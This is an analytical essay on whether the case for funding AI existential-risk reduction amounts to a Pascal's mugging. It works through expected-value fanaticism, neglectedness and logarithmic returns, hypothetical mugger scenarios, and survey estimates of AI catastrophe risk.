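# Probability, neglect and Pascal's mugging in the case for funding AI risk

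## The argument and the objection

Some charities and private donors fund work to lower the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, including human extinction. Some critics argue that the case for this spending rests on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and that the same reasoning would oblige a person to give money to anyone who makes an extravagant enough threat. This problem is usually called Pascal's mugging. Defenders often reply that the danger is not improbable and that too little money goes towards reducing it, so their case does not depend on tiny probabilities.

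In January 2015 a commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, gave this reply. The commenter saw some merit in the idea that AI is a low-probability risk, but thought it a serious problem even at "5 or 10 percent of existential risk in the next century". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The commenter added that all such risks are badly underfunded and that AI had long been worse off than the rest. "Underfunded" is a stronger claim than "neglected", because it means that a problem receives less than its expected value warrants, not just that it receives little money or work.

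The commenter's figure is also a share of total existential risk, not a probability. If the total risk this century were 20 percent, AI's tenth would be 2 percent, and if the total were 1 percent, it would be 0.1 percent.

In *The Great AI Swindle*, an essay for the website Edge, the writer and company founder Dylan Evans (2015) granted that superintelligent machines might pose a danger but thought that the century held "many other more pressing and more probable risks". He gave a less flattering version of the defence. On his account, people who worry about AI answer that others already discuss those risks at length, so even a very low probability of being wiped out by machines deserves some brainpower. Evans called that answer a Pascal's mugging. He argued that once the calculation includes billions of imaginary future people, a few million dollars will look well spent however slim the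 chance of success. He also accused the advocates of vanity and of having found a lucrative income, but that charge, fair or not, has no bearing on the arithmetic.

The two texts address partly different arguments. Evans criticizes people who concede that the probability is very low and then argue from neglect, whereas the LessWrong commenter cites neglect in addition to a probability that is already substantial. Evans did have real opponents, though. In an older LessWrong thread, another commenter wrote that most existential risks were getting reasonable attention or soon would, and that AI was especially difficult to understand. This commenter preferred to argue from that lack of understanding and to some degree avoid debates over probability, but did not claim that this approach was better. Even this commenter put the risk from AI at 5 percent or more.

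### Expected value and the mugger's offer

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an introductory essay on small chances of great value, illustrates the idea with charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, so its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives. A donor who goes by expected value chooses B, although B will most likely save nobody. The same donor would also choose a charity with a 0.1 percent chance of saving 10,000 people, or one with a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷, over Charity A, because each has an expected value of 10 lives. Many people stop agreeing somewhere along that series, but the expected value calculation gives no reason to stop at any particular point.

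A Pascal's mugging lies at the far end of such a series, where a tiny probability of an enormous payoff determines the choice, even though that choice seems absurd. *Pascal's mugging* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, named the problem. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field of AI risk. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that the infinite reward of heaven makes belief in God the better bet even if God probably does not exist. A three-page dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also called *Pascal's mugging* (2009), retells the problem with smaller numbers and is easier to follow.

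A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for the 10 livres in his wallet and promises to bring back 100 the next day. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres, which at those odds would be worth 20 livres in expectation. Pascal declines because he thinks the mugger is far less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100. As long as the probability Pascal assigns falls at least in proportion to the size of the promise, a larger promise will not persuade him.

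The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant, and Pascal answers 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger names the payoff only after hearing this answer. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100, so he hands over the wallet.

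Pascal loses because he commits to the same probability for every possible promise before he hears the mugger's. If he had said that his chance of receiving N days was 1 in 10N, the offer would have been worth a tenth of a day for any N, and he would have kept his money. It is harder to say whether a reasonable person may scale doubt in this way, and Yudkowsky's original version gives a reason to think that one standard theory of probability does not allow it.

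In *Pascal’s Mugging* a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. In this arrow notation for very large numbers, 3^3 is 27 and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and the stranger's number has one more arrow. The argument uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, to assign probabilities. It gives a hypothesis a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it, so each extra bit halves the probability.

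An extra arrow adds very little to the length of the description, so a probability based on that length falls much more slowly than the number of victims grows. Suppose the arrow adds 10 bits. The probability then falls by a factor of 1,024, but the step from 3^3 to 3^^3 multiplies the number of victims by about 282 billion, so the expected number of deaths rises by a factor of about 276 million. The next arrow raises it by a factor too long to write out.

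Readers of the post soon objected that a being with such powers might be just as likely to kill the people because he had received the money, in which case the two possibilities cancel. But with stakes this large, they have to cancel exactly. Another reader replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance would predict, and even the smallest difference in probability, multiplied by 3^^^^3, favors paying. Yudkowsky had no solution. He would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay. He considered a penalty for hypotheses that require a lot of computation, but he called it a hack and doubted that it was true.

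Yudkowsky later complained that Bostrom's retelling had hidden the difficulty. A sceptic can reject an offer of 10¹⁸ happy days by putting the chance that a stranger has magical powers below 1 in 10¹⁸, and Yudkowsky was willing to do so. He thought the real puzzle arises only with numbers far larger than anything in the visible universe, which holds about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so ordinary claims about humanity's future do not raise it. Evans uses the term more broadly, with some justification. A 10⁻²⁶ probability of saving 10²⁷ people involves no numbers of that size, but it still strikes many people as a bad reason to let someone die.

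### Fanaticism, and why zero is no easy escape

The general view behind Pascal's mugging is called fanaticism. In Kosonen's formal statement, for any probability p above zero, however small, and any finite utility u, there is some U so large that a probability p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value has to accept this, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever U is greater than u/p. If u is one life and p is one in a trillion, any U above a trillion lives is enough.

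The view has serious arguments behind it, despite its name. Suppose you have one year left to live. A devil offers you instead a 0.999 chance of ten happy years, with immediate death otherwise. You accept, and he offers a hundred years at 0.999², then a thousand at 0.999³. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and your chance of getting it by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, your chance of living beyond today is less than 1 in 10²¹. To avoid that result, you must hold either that at some step no gain, however large, makes up for so slight a loss of probability, or that a series of improvements can end in something worse than its starting point.

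Another argument makes no use of expected value at all. Compare Safe, which produces one happy life for certain, with Risky, which produces four with probability 0.28 and otherwise none. Imagine also a distant planet that nobody here can affect. It will hold no happy lives in the very case where Risky pays off, and one, two or three, with probability 0.24 each, in the other cases. Now add the two places together:

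| Total happy lives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plus the planet | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Risky plus the planet | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Risky plus the planet is clearly better, since the only difference is that some of the probability has moved from one life to four. If events on a planet beyond our reach should not affect our choice, then Risky is also better on its own. The construction works for any smaller probability if the payoff is large enough. Kosonen does not treat this as proof, because once gambles may have infinitely many outcomes, the principle about distant planets conflicts with the principle that favours better odds of better results, so one of them must fail in some cases.

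One could refuse the mugger more simply by giving his story a probability of zero, since zero times any payoff is zero. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, notes that some critics of the original wager question whether a rational person must give God a positive probability. But a probability of zero can never rise, whatever the evidence, because Bayes's rule multiplies the old probability of a hypothesis by a factor that reflects how well it predicted the evidence. Someone who began at one in a quadrillion, and then saw something a quadrillion times more likely if the mugger's story were true than if it were false, would come to think the story about as likely as not. The same evidence would not move someone who began at zero, who would also have to refuse to bet a penny on the story for any prize. A critic who gave AI catastrophe a probability of zero would be in the same position,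 and no accident or experiment could change their mind.

### Large stakes and small probabilities

Yudkowsky has never accepted that the case for work on AI risk is a mugging. In *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2009) criticised people who hear of a large payoff, think of Pascal's wager, and assume without checking that the probability must be tiny. His example was cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. He thought known neuroscience gave it a substantial chance of working, regardless of the size of the reward. In his view, Pascal's wager fails because the probability is minute and equally minute probabilities favour the opposite choice.

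The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Pascal’s mugging* likewise reserves the term for cases that combine very high stakes with very small probabilities. An essay on the same forum, *AI risk is not a Pascal’s wager*, argues that a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI is an ordinary probability, of a kind that people act on all the time. If the estimate is right, this answers Evans on the likelihood of extinction, but not on the chance of preventing it, which he mentioned separately.

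A small probability may not be enough to make an argument a Pascal's mugging. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of voting. It cites an estimate that the chance of casting the decisive vote among 10 million voters is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, yet people who vote in the hope of swaying the result do not seem to be victims of a mugging.

Yudkowsky also tried to stop his own side from using the argument that Evans attacked. He told colleagues at his institute never to answer "AI risks are small" with "a small probability is still worth addressing". He wrote that this reply sounds like an attempt to end the debate over probability, and like something people say to defend a weak case. He thought they should dispute the premise instead, since he put the risk at no less than 5 percent. Elsewhere he raised a more basic objection, that a person who says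 the probability can be as low as you like has stopped responding to evidence. He also thought it unnecessary to rely on tiny chances. With several powerful technologies on the way, he argued, anyone who finds a project with a minute chance of affecting humanity's fate should expect to find another with a moderate chance, and should fund that one instead. He meant this as a rule for whole projects and lines of effort, not for each donated dollar.

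That last argument rests on the empirical assumptions that moderate chances exist and that money can move to them, and Yudkowsky conceded that donors to asteroid defence may not be willing to switch. It also gives no guidance to a donor who has looked at the evidence and arrived at a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The defence provides no threshold between a 5 percent danger, which is clearly not a mugging, and Bostrom's 10⁻¹⁶, which clearly is.

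*Big bang, low bar* (2023), a paper on how the public debate handles AI risk, proposes that the greater the potential damage, the lower the probability at which people should take a risk seriously. This is common sense for moderate stakes, but as the stakes grow, the threshold falls almost without limit. The essay *My adventures in demonology* observes that if extinction would prevent more than 10⁴⁶ possible future lives, the threshold might have to be below 10⁻⁴⁶, far lower than the probability Pascal assigned to the mugger's promise.

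The defence from probability and neglect therefore raises two questions. Does considering neglect as well as probability rule out muggings, or does a long shot still qualify if nobody else is funding it? And if only a minimum probability can rule them out, what could determine that minimum, other than the wish to include AI risk and exclude the mugging?

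## How neglect enters the calculation, and why it does not keep muggings out

Charities and donors often use the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework to compare causes. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, created it, and 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, developed a numerical version. The framework gives the clearest account of what neglect adds to a case for funding.

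### Three factors and one product

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from the good that one more dollar, or one more year of work, would do. This is hard to estimate directly, so the article splits it into three fractions:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

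The fractions measure importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Multiplying them cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar.

Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year and the world spends $10 million a year fighting it. Solving 1 percent of the problem saves 100 lives. Suppose also that a 1 percent increase in spending solves 0.1 percent of the problem. One extra dollar raises spending by 0.00001 percent, so it saves 100 × 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.0001 lives, or one life per $10,000. If the world already spent $100 million a year and the other two factors stayed the same, saving a life would cost $100,000.

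This product already includes probability. Removing a danger that has a 10 percent chance of occurring is worth a tenth as much as removing one that is sure to occur, so the probability of a catastrophe belongs in importance. The chance that the work succeeds belongs in tractability, where 80,000 Hours gives a 10 percent chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a guaranteed 10 percent reduction in it. The product is therefore an expected value per dollar.

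*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the middle terms cancel, so replacing them with the number of dragons in Westeros would give the same answer. A draft from October 2025, *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, replies that many critics are thinking of the informal version of the framework, not the formal one. That is a fair defence of the formula, which is true by definition. But because the formula only restates expected value per dollar, it also admits every mugging that expected value admits.

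The split is useful because funders can look up how much money a cause receives but usually have to guess at tractability. If they assume that tractability is about the same across causes, differences in funding strongly affect the ranking. That assumption depends on a particular view of how returns diminish.

### Logarithmic returns

People who work on a problem tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives an example from global health. In the 2000s, expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Now that other funders have taken most of those opportunities, the cheapest life-saving programmes cost around $3,000 per life saved.

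The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of spending buys the same amount of progress. Owen Cotton-Barratt derived this in a series of essays for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. He considered a problem that is solved once spending reaches some threshold, when nobody knows even the threshold's order of magnitude. If the lowest plausible threshold is a, the highest is b, and every order of magnitude between them is equally likely, then the chance of success by the time spending reaches x is ln(x/a) / ln(b/a), and the chance that the next dollar completes the work is 1 / (x ln(b/a)).

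If the plausible costs run from $1 million to $10 billion, they span four tenfold increases, each with a 25 percent chance of success. At $10 million, the next dollar has about a 1.1 in 100 million chance of completing the work. At $1 billion, the chance is a hundredth of that.

A second essay by Cotton-Barratt extends the result to fields that contain many separate problems. It assumes that the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. Under these assumptions, returns are roughly logarithmic whether researchers choose their problems well or badly. In one simple model, researchers worked in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before. The rate of return after 1,000 units of work was about a quarter of the rate after 200 units.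 With exactly logarithmic returns, it would have been a fifth.

Let x be the money a cause receives and let s combine its importance and tractability. If the total value of the work is s × ln(x), the value of the next dollar is the derivative, s/x. If two causes have the same s, a dollar for the one that receives $1 million does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar for the one that receives $1 billion. As x approaches zero, the value of the next dollar grows without limit, and at zero it is undefined. The formula for total value fails there too, because ln(x) falls towards minus infinity, which would mean that work with no funding does unlimited harm.

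Some critics doubt that returns diminish so reliably even for established causes. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that a firm with increasing returns can expand and undercut its rivals until those returns run out, but that charities often lack donors who would pay for such an expansion. A reply to the essay questions some of the evidence that returns to research diminish. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, yet each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year. Returns have therefore diminished if measured by percentage gains, but not if measured by the number of transistors added.

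### A cause with one dollar a year

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.1 and that work to prevent it receives $200 million a year. Someone then describes a far-fetched danger that would be just as harmful and just as tractable, but work on it receives only $1 a year.

L is the harm, t is the tractability and q is the probability of the far-fetched danger. The next dollar for AI risk is worth 0.1 × L × t / 200,000,000, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × L × t. The next dollar for the far-fetched cause is worth q × L × t. L and t cancel, so the dollar for the far-fetched cause is worth more whenever q is above 5 in 10 billion.

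In this mugging, the far-fetched cause wins because its probability is divided by 1 instead of by 200 million. The usual mugging relies on a larger and larger payoff, whereas here the threshold would be the same whether the harm was eight billion deaths or eight. Bostrom's Pascal could have saved himself by doubting the promise more as it grew, but that kind of doubt does not prevent this mugging.

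A single far-fetched cause would receive little money. If q is one in a million, the first extra dollar for the cause is worth 2,000 times as much as a dollar for AI risk, but the advantage disappears once the cause receives $2,000 a year. With logarithmic returns, a funder should divide money among otherwise equal causes in proportion to their probabilities, which seems a reasonable way to treat one odd idea. But far-fetched dangers are easy to invent, and a million like this one would together receive $2 billion a year, ten times the budget for AI risk.

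### A pint of ale

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour describes a case in which nobody else can fund the proposed cause. A stranger in a pub tells a modern descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The brewery that makes Pascal's ale also develops vaccines and is close to finishing the only one that would work. But it is £2 short on its electricity bill, and unless someone buys another pint, the supplier will cut off the power.

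Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion, and the brewery story a probability of one in a million if the plague part is true, so the whole tale has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. He accepts, from academic literature the stranger has brought, that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, or about ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) lives. The pint therefore saves ten lives in expectation.

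Pascal objects that some other disaster will probably end humanity anyway, and puts the chance of that at 99 percent. This reduces the expected value to a tenth of a life. Pascal buys the pint after the stranger converts that to 200 days, although by the stranger's own figure of 20,000 days in a life it should be 2,000.

Even after this reduction, saving a life through the pint costs £20, far less than the $3,000 or so that the best malaria programmes need. This advantage comes entirely from counting future generations. If Pascal counted only the eight billion people alive today, the pint would save 0.000008 lives in expectation, at £250,000 per life. The large stakes the stranger needs come from ordinary estimates of how long Earth will stay habitable, not from magic powers.

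The stranger also takes care to say that no other laboratory is close to a vaccine and that no other pub sells this beer. These details help his case because, if a thousand other customers were about to order the same ale, Pascal's £2 would almost certainly make no difference even if the plague were real. A donor who looks for neglected causes would find this one especially attractive.

In the second half of the dialogue, Balfour presents a version of the mugging that needs no stranger. Driving to one grocery shop rather than another might slightly raise the chance of a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal can invent a similar story about the other shop, but the two probabilities are unlikely to be exactly equal. Nobody spends money on preventing either collision, so neglect does not help him choose between the shops.

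### Three readings of "probable and underfunded"

The defence of AI-risk funding is ambiguous about how probability and neglect combine. On one reading they are multiplied, as in the 80,000 Hours guide, which says that the three factors roughly "multiply together" and that a pressing problem may "excel dramatically on one" of them. Extreme neglect can then make up for a tiny probability, so the $1 cause qualifies.

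Alternatively, probability and neglect could be two conditions that a cause must meet separately. Suppose a funder requires a probability of at least 1 percent and current spending of less than $1 billion a year. AI risk, with a probability of 10 percent and spending of $200 million, meets both. The $1 cause, with a probability of one in a million, fails however little money it has. But the probability condition is enough to exclude muggings. The spending condition excludes only well-funded problems, so the funder could drop it without letting any muggings in. The funder would still have to explain why the minimum probability is 1 percent and not 1 in 10,000.

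A funder could also use neglect to break ties between causes it already considers probable. Suppose two dangers each have a probability of 0.1, with equal stakes and tractability, but one receives $200 million and the other $8 billion. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar is worth 40 times as much in the first. This is the most defensible use of neglect, because both causes have enough money for logarithmic returns to be plausible. It also fits the reasoning of the 2015 LessWrong commenter, who took the danger to be substantial before mentioning the lack of funding.

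Using neglect as a tie-breaker doesn't help when the more neglected danger is also the less probable one. Suppose the better-funded danger still has a probability of 0.1 but the other has only 0.02. Expected value favours the less probable one by a factor of eight. A funder who accepts that result has gone back to calculating expected value, and one who rejects it needs a reason to put probability first. Either way, someone has to decide beforehand which causes are probable enough to compare.

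Some critics think neglect gets too much weight even among established causes. *Neglectedness is overrated* argues that effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their time and money, often treat a cause's high profile as a reason not to worry about it. *Against neglectedness* makes a similar objection to 80,000 Hours, which had listed about $8 billion a year in US government spending on climate change as an argument against working on the problem. In the comments, someone replying on behalf of 80,000 Hours conceded that such complications probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change, but denied that they reverse the ranking.

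In the strict sense, a cause is underfunded if the next dollar has a higher expected value there than elsewhere. For AI risk, that expected value is p × L × t / x, where p is the probability of catastrophe and x is current spending. If p falls to a tenth, so does the expected value, and the case for calling AI risk underfunded weakens. Because this case already depends on p, citing the probability of catastrophe as a further reason for funding counts it twice.

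Counting probability twice can cause a large error. Suppose two causes differ only in probability, one at 0.1 and the other at 0.01. The next dollar is worth ten times as much in the more probable cause. If a funder multiplies each value by the cause's probability again, the more probable cause appears 100 times as valuable. 80,000 Hours warns that informal use of the framework can lead to double counting, and offers the exact definitions partly to prevent this.

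The strict sense of "neglected" does not exclude muggings either. At a probability of one in a million, the $1 cause is underfunded relative to AI risk by a factor of 2,000. The word may also apply to too many causes to be very useful. *Everything is neglected* argues that almost every cause receives less than it "should" when total charitable giving is fixed, and that donors ought to compare a cause with the alternatives they might realistically fund.

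### Neglect as evidence against a cause

A natural reply to the $1 example is that outlandish causes receive no money because they are outlandish. If other funders have some judgment, the fact that they don't fund a cause is some evidence against it.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes this reply precise with a model in which the value of the next dollar is (P + u) / r, where r is current funding, P is the importance and tractability you can see, and u is the part you can't. Suppose two causes look equally good to you, but one receives $10 million and the other $1 million. If other people fund causes at random, u is zero on average and the next dollar is worth ten times as much in the smaller cause. But if they know u, share your values and move their money to wherever it does most good, the next dollar ends up worth the same in both, so the smaller cause must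 be a tenth as promising as the larger one. Causes with no money at all are then the worst, because even their first dollar would do less good than a dollar elsewhere.

Real funders fall somewhere between these extremes, so neglect should count for less than s/x implies. But to cancel the whole advantage of the $1 cause, the lack of funding would have to lower one's estimate of its promise by a factor of 200 million. That is a lot to infer from the absence of other donors, especially if none of them has examined the idea. Balfour's brewery, for example, has no foundation funding because nobody outside the pub has heard of it. And if Pascal has already given the story a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ because it sounds absurd, he cannot lower that figure again on the grounds that absurd stories attract no funding.

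The reply also counts against AI risk, which for years received little money. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when a cause is "neglected for bad reasons", an important one being that other people do not value the cause. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* also recommends looking for causes that others undervalue because of different values, since that kind of neglect is not a sign that the cause is unpromising. Defenders of AI-risk funding can say that most donors give little weight to the interests of future generations. Balfour's stranger can give the same explanation, since the plague would also mostly harm people who do not exist yet. This explanation can show that neglect is not evidence against a danger without showing that the danger is real.

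### What the first dollars buy

Another reply is to question the assumption that the two problems are equally tractable. In the $1 example, doubling spending solves the same fraction of either problem, so going from $1 to $2 would have to reduce the far-fetched danger by as large a fraction as an extra $200 million would reduce the danger from AI. Hardly any real problem would shrink that much with one extra dollar.

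A comment under *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. If every dollar brings the drug equally close, doubling funding from $1 million achieves 0.1 percent of the task, and doubling it from $100 million achieves 10 percent. Tractability rises in proportion to funding and exactly offsets the fall in neglectedness, so the next dollar is worth the same at either level. If both causes in the $1 example had constant returns, with the same progress per dollar, neglect would make no difference, and the far-fetched cause would win only if its probability were above 0.1.

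In practice, the first dollars may do less than later ones. *A cause can be too neglected* illustrates this with animals that almost nobody campaigns for, such as baitfish and the rodents people feed to pet snakes. Someone has to gather the basic knowledge, start an organisation staffed by beginners, and persuade the public to care about an issue it has never heard of. Feng argues that returns usually follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, rapid growth and then a plateau, and gives solar energy as an example. Some projects yield almost nothing until they are complete, and *Against neglectedness* gives vaccines and the elimination of an infectious disease as examples.

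Supporters of logarithmic returns mostly accept these limits. Cotton-Barratt claimed only that returns are logarithmic "over a reasonable range" and said the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field. The 80,000 Hours guide allows for increasing returns when fewer than 100 people work on an issue. In Cotton-Barratt's example of nuclear fusion, an extra $100 today has almost no chance of completing the work but may still bring the eventual solution closer.

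Set-up costs are a good reason not to scatter single dollars over strange new causes. They are less of an obstacle to a large donor, who can pay them and reach the steeper part of the curve, so a commenter on *A cause can be too neglected* suggests judging neglect by the size of the planned investment. But set-up costs don't keep muggings out, because a mugger can always claim that someone else has paid them. Balfour's stranger says that the brewery has already built the laboratory and nearly finished the vaccine, and that only the last £2 is missing.

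The simplest change to the formula is to add a constant to current spending, so that the next dollar is worth k/(x + x₀) instead of s/x. Here k plays the same role as s. The constant x₀ could stand for work that nobody has recorded, or for help from neighbouring fields. At zero spending the next dollar is worth k/x₀, a finite amount, and for causes with far more money than x₀ the formula hardly changes. With the figures from the $1 example, the far-fetched cause now wins only above these probabilities:

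| Constant x₀ | Probability above which the far-fetched cause wins |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2 billion |
| $100,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| $1 million | about 1 in 2,000 |
| $10 million | about 1 in 210 |

80,000 Hours has a similar safeguard. Its highest score for neglectedness covers every cause that receives $100,000 a year or less, and without a thorough search, it assumes that any problem already receives at least $1 million. Its stated reason is that even obscure problems usually attract some group's attention, so the rule was not designed to stop muggings. But the $1 million minimum also raises the threshold in the $1 example to 1 in 2,000.

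The constant does not capture set-up costs, because under the new formula the first dollar is still worth more than any later one. The threshold also depends heavily on the choice of x₀. A funder who wants to exclude a cause with a probability of 1 in 1,000 can do so by setting x₀ at $10 million but not at $1 million, so the choice needs its own justification, such as an estimate of unrecorded work.

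The table also assumes that both dangers would do the same amount of harm. With x₀ at $1 million, a story with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, like the one Bostrom's mugger told, would outrank AI risk if the harm it described were about 5 trillion times as great, and a mugger can claim that much.

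## The chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

The worked examples so far used 0.1 as the baseline risk, the probability that an AI catastrophe happens if the donor does nothing. A donor also has to consider the difference-making probability, the probability that a donation prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. This second probability may be many orders of magnitude lower than the baseline risk, and people who deny that AI risk is a Pascal's mugging often mention only the baseline.

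### Estimates of the baseline risk

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its most quoted question, it asks them how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline, and it covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the 2023 results and compares them with the answers of an audience at Harvard.

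AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent responded, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

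Other groups have answered related questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a news report on that study, also mentions an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) tested 241 language models from 33 developers on the AI Impacts question. Fifty-nine people due to attend a summit on existential risk, including leaders of the field, also gave estimates in February 2026.

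| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 1,489 AI researchers, December 2024 | The same, combining three versions of the question | Median 10%, mean 18.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | Human extinction from AI this century | About 3% |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
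| Audience at a Harvard event, before it began | The AI Impacts question, slightly reworded | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | The AI Impacts question | 10% |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from each of 24 AI risks by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |

These answers differ in what they measure and in how much weight they deserve as evidence. For the 272 experts, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and humanity could recover from a disaster of that size. The people at Harvard and at the summit had chosen to attend, which probably explains part of their pessimism. The language models learned from text that probably includes earlier surveys, so their agreement with researchers adds little independent evidence.

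A funder who gives every researcher's answer equal weight should use the mean rather than the median, because weighting the answers equally means averaging them. In the latest survey the mean is about 18 percent, although a minority with very high estimates accounts for much of it. The doubling of the median from 5 to 10 percent between 2023 and 2024 overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a modest shift can move the median from one to the next. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

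Some critics doubt that such numbers mean much. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey answered 1 percent or less and another quarter answered 25 percent or more. He argues that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that this field "can’t agree on anything". Prominent individuals disagree even more, with estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) ranging from under 0.01 percent, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

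People who give high estimates sometimes admit that those estimates have little support. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

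The surveys may also attract people who already worry. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in one. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of its questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the results are too high. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method by noting that three versions of the extinction question were assigned at random, and each produced a median of 5 or 10 percent in 2023. So no single wording produced the result, but Dietterich's complaint applies to all three versions.

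*The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that nobody has an objective probability of catastrophe, but treats experts' subjective estimates as useful for setting priorities. One of Hanania's readers argued that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for much the same policy. The difference matters to a funder who compares causes, because the higher figure makes the same work 8.5 times as valuable. But the reader's point is a fair reply to the charge that the danger is fanciful, since even 1 percent is 100 trillion times the probability that Bostrom's Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise. And a critic who thinks that nobody can estimate the risk has no basis for calling it tiny. None of this shows that such rough estimates are sound enough to act on.

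Another of Hanania's readers suspected that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to restrict AI before it becomes dangerous. If so, their low estimates already include the effect of those restrictions. That makes the estimates the right baseline for a single donor, who can take what everyone else will do as given, but not for a government deciding whether to act, because the forecasters have already assumed what it will decide.

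### God's coin

In April 2026, a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum argued that AI work could be a Pascal's mugging even if the baseline risk is high. It asks readers to imagine that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he reminds you how many people's fates depend on the coin.

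You say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger answers that it cannot be one, because the probability of hell is 50 percent. His reply gives you no reason to pay, because you can agree that hell is likely and still think that handing over your wallet will do nothing to prevent it.

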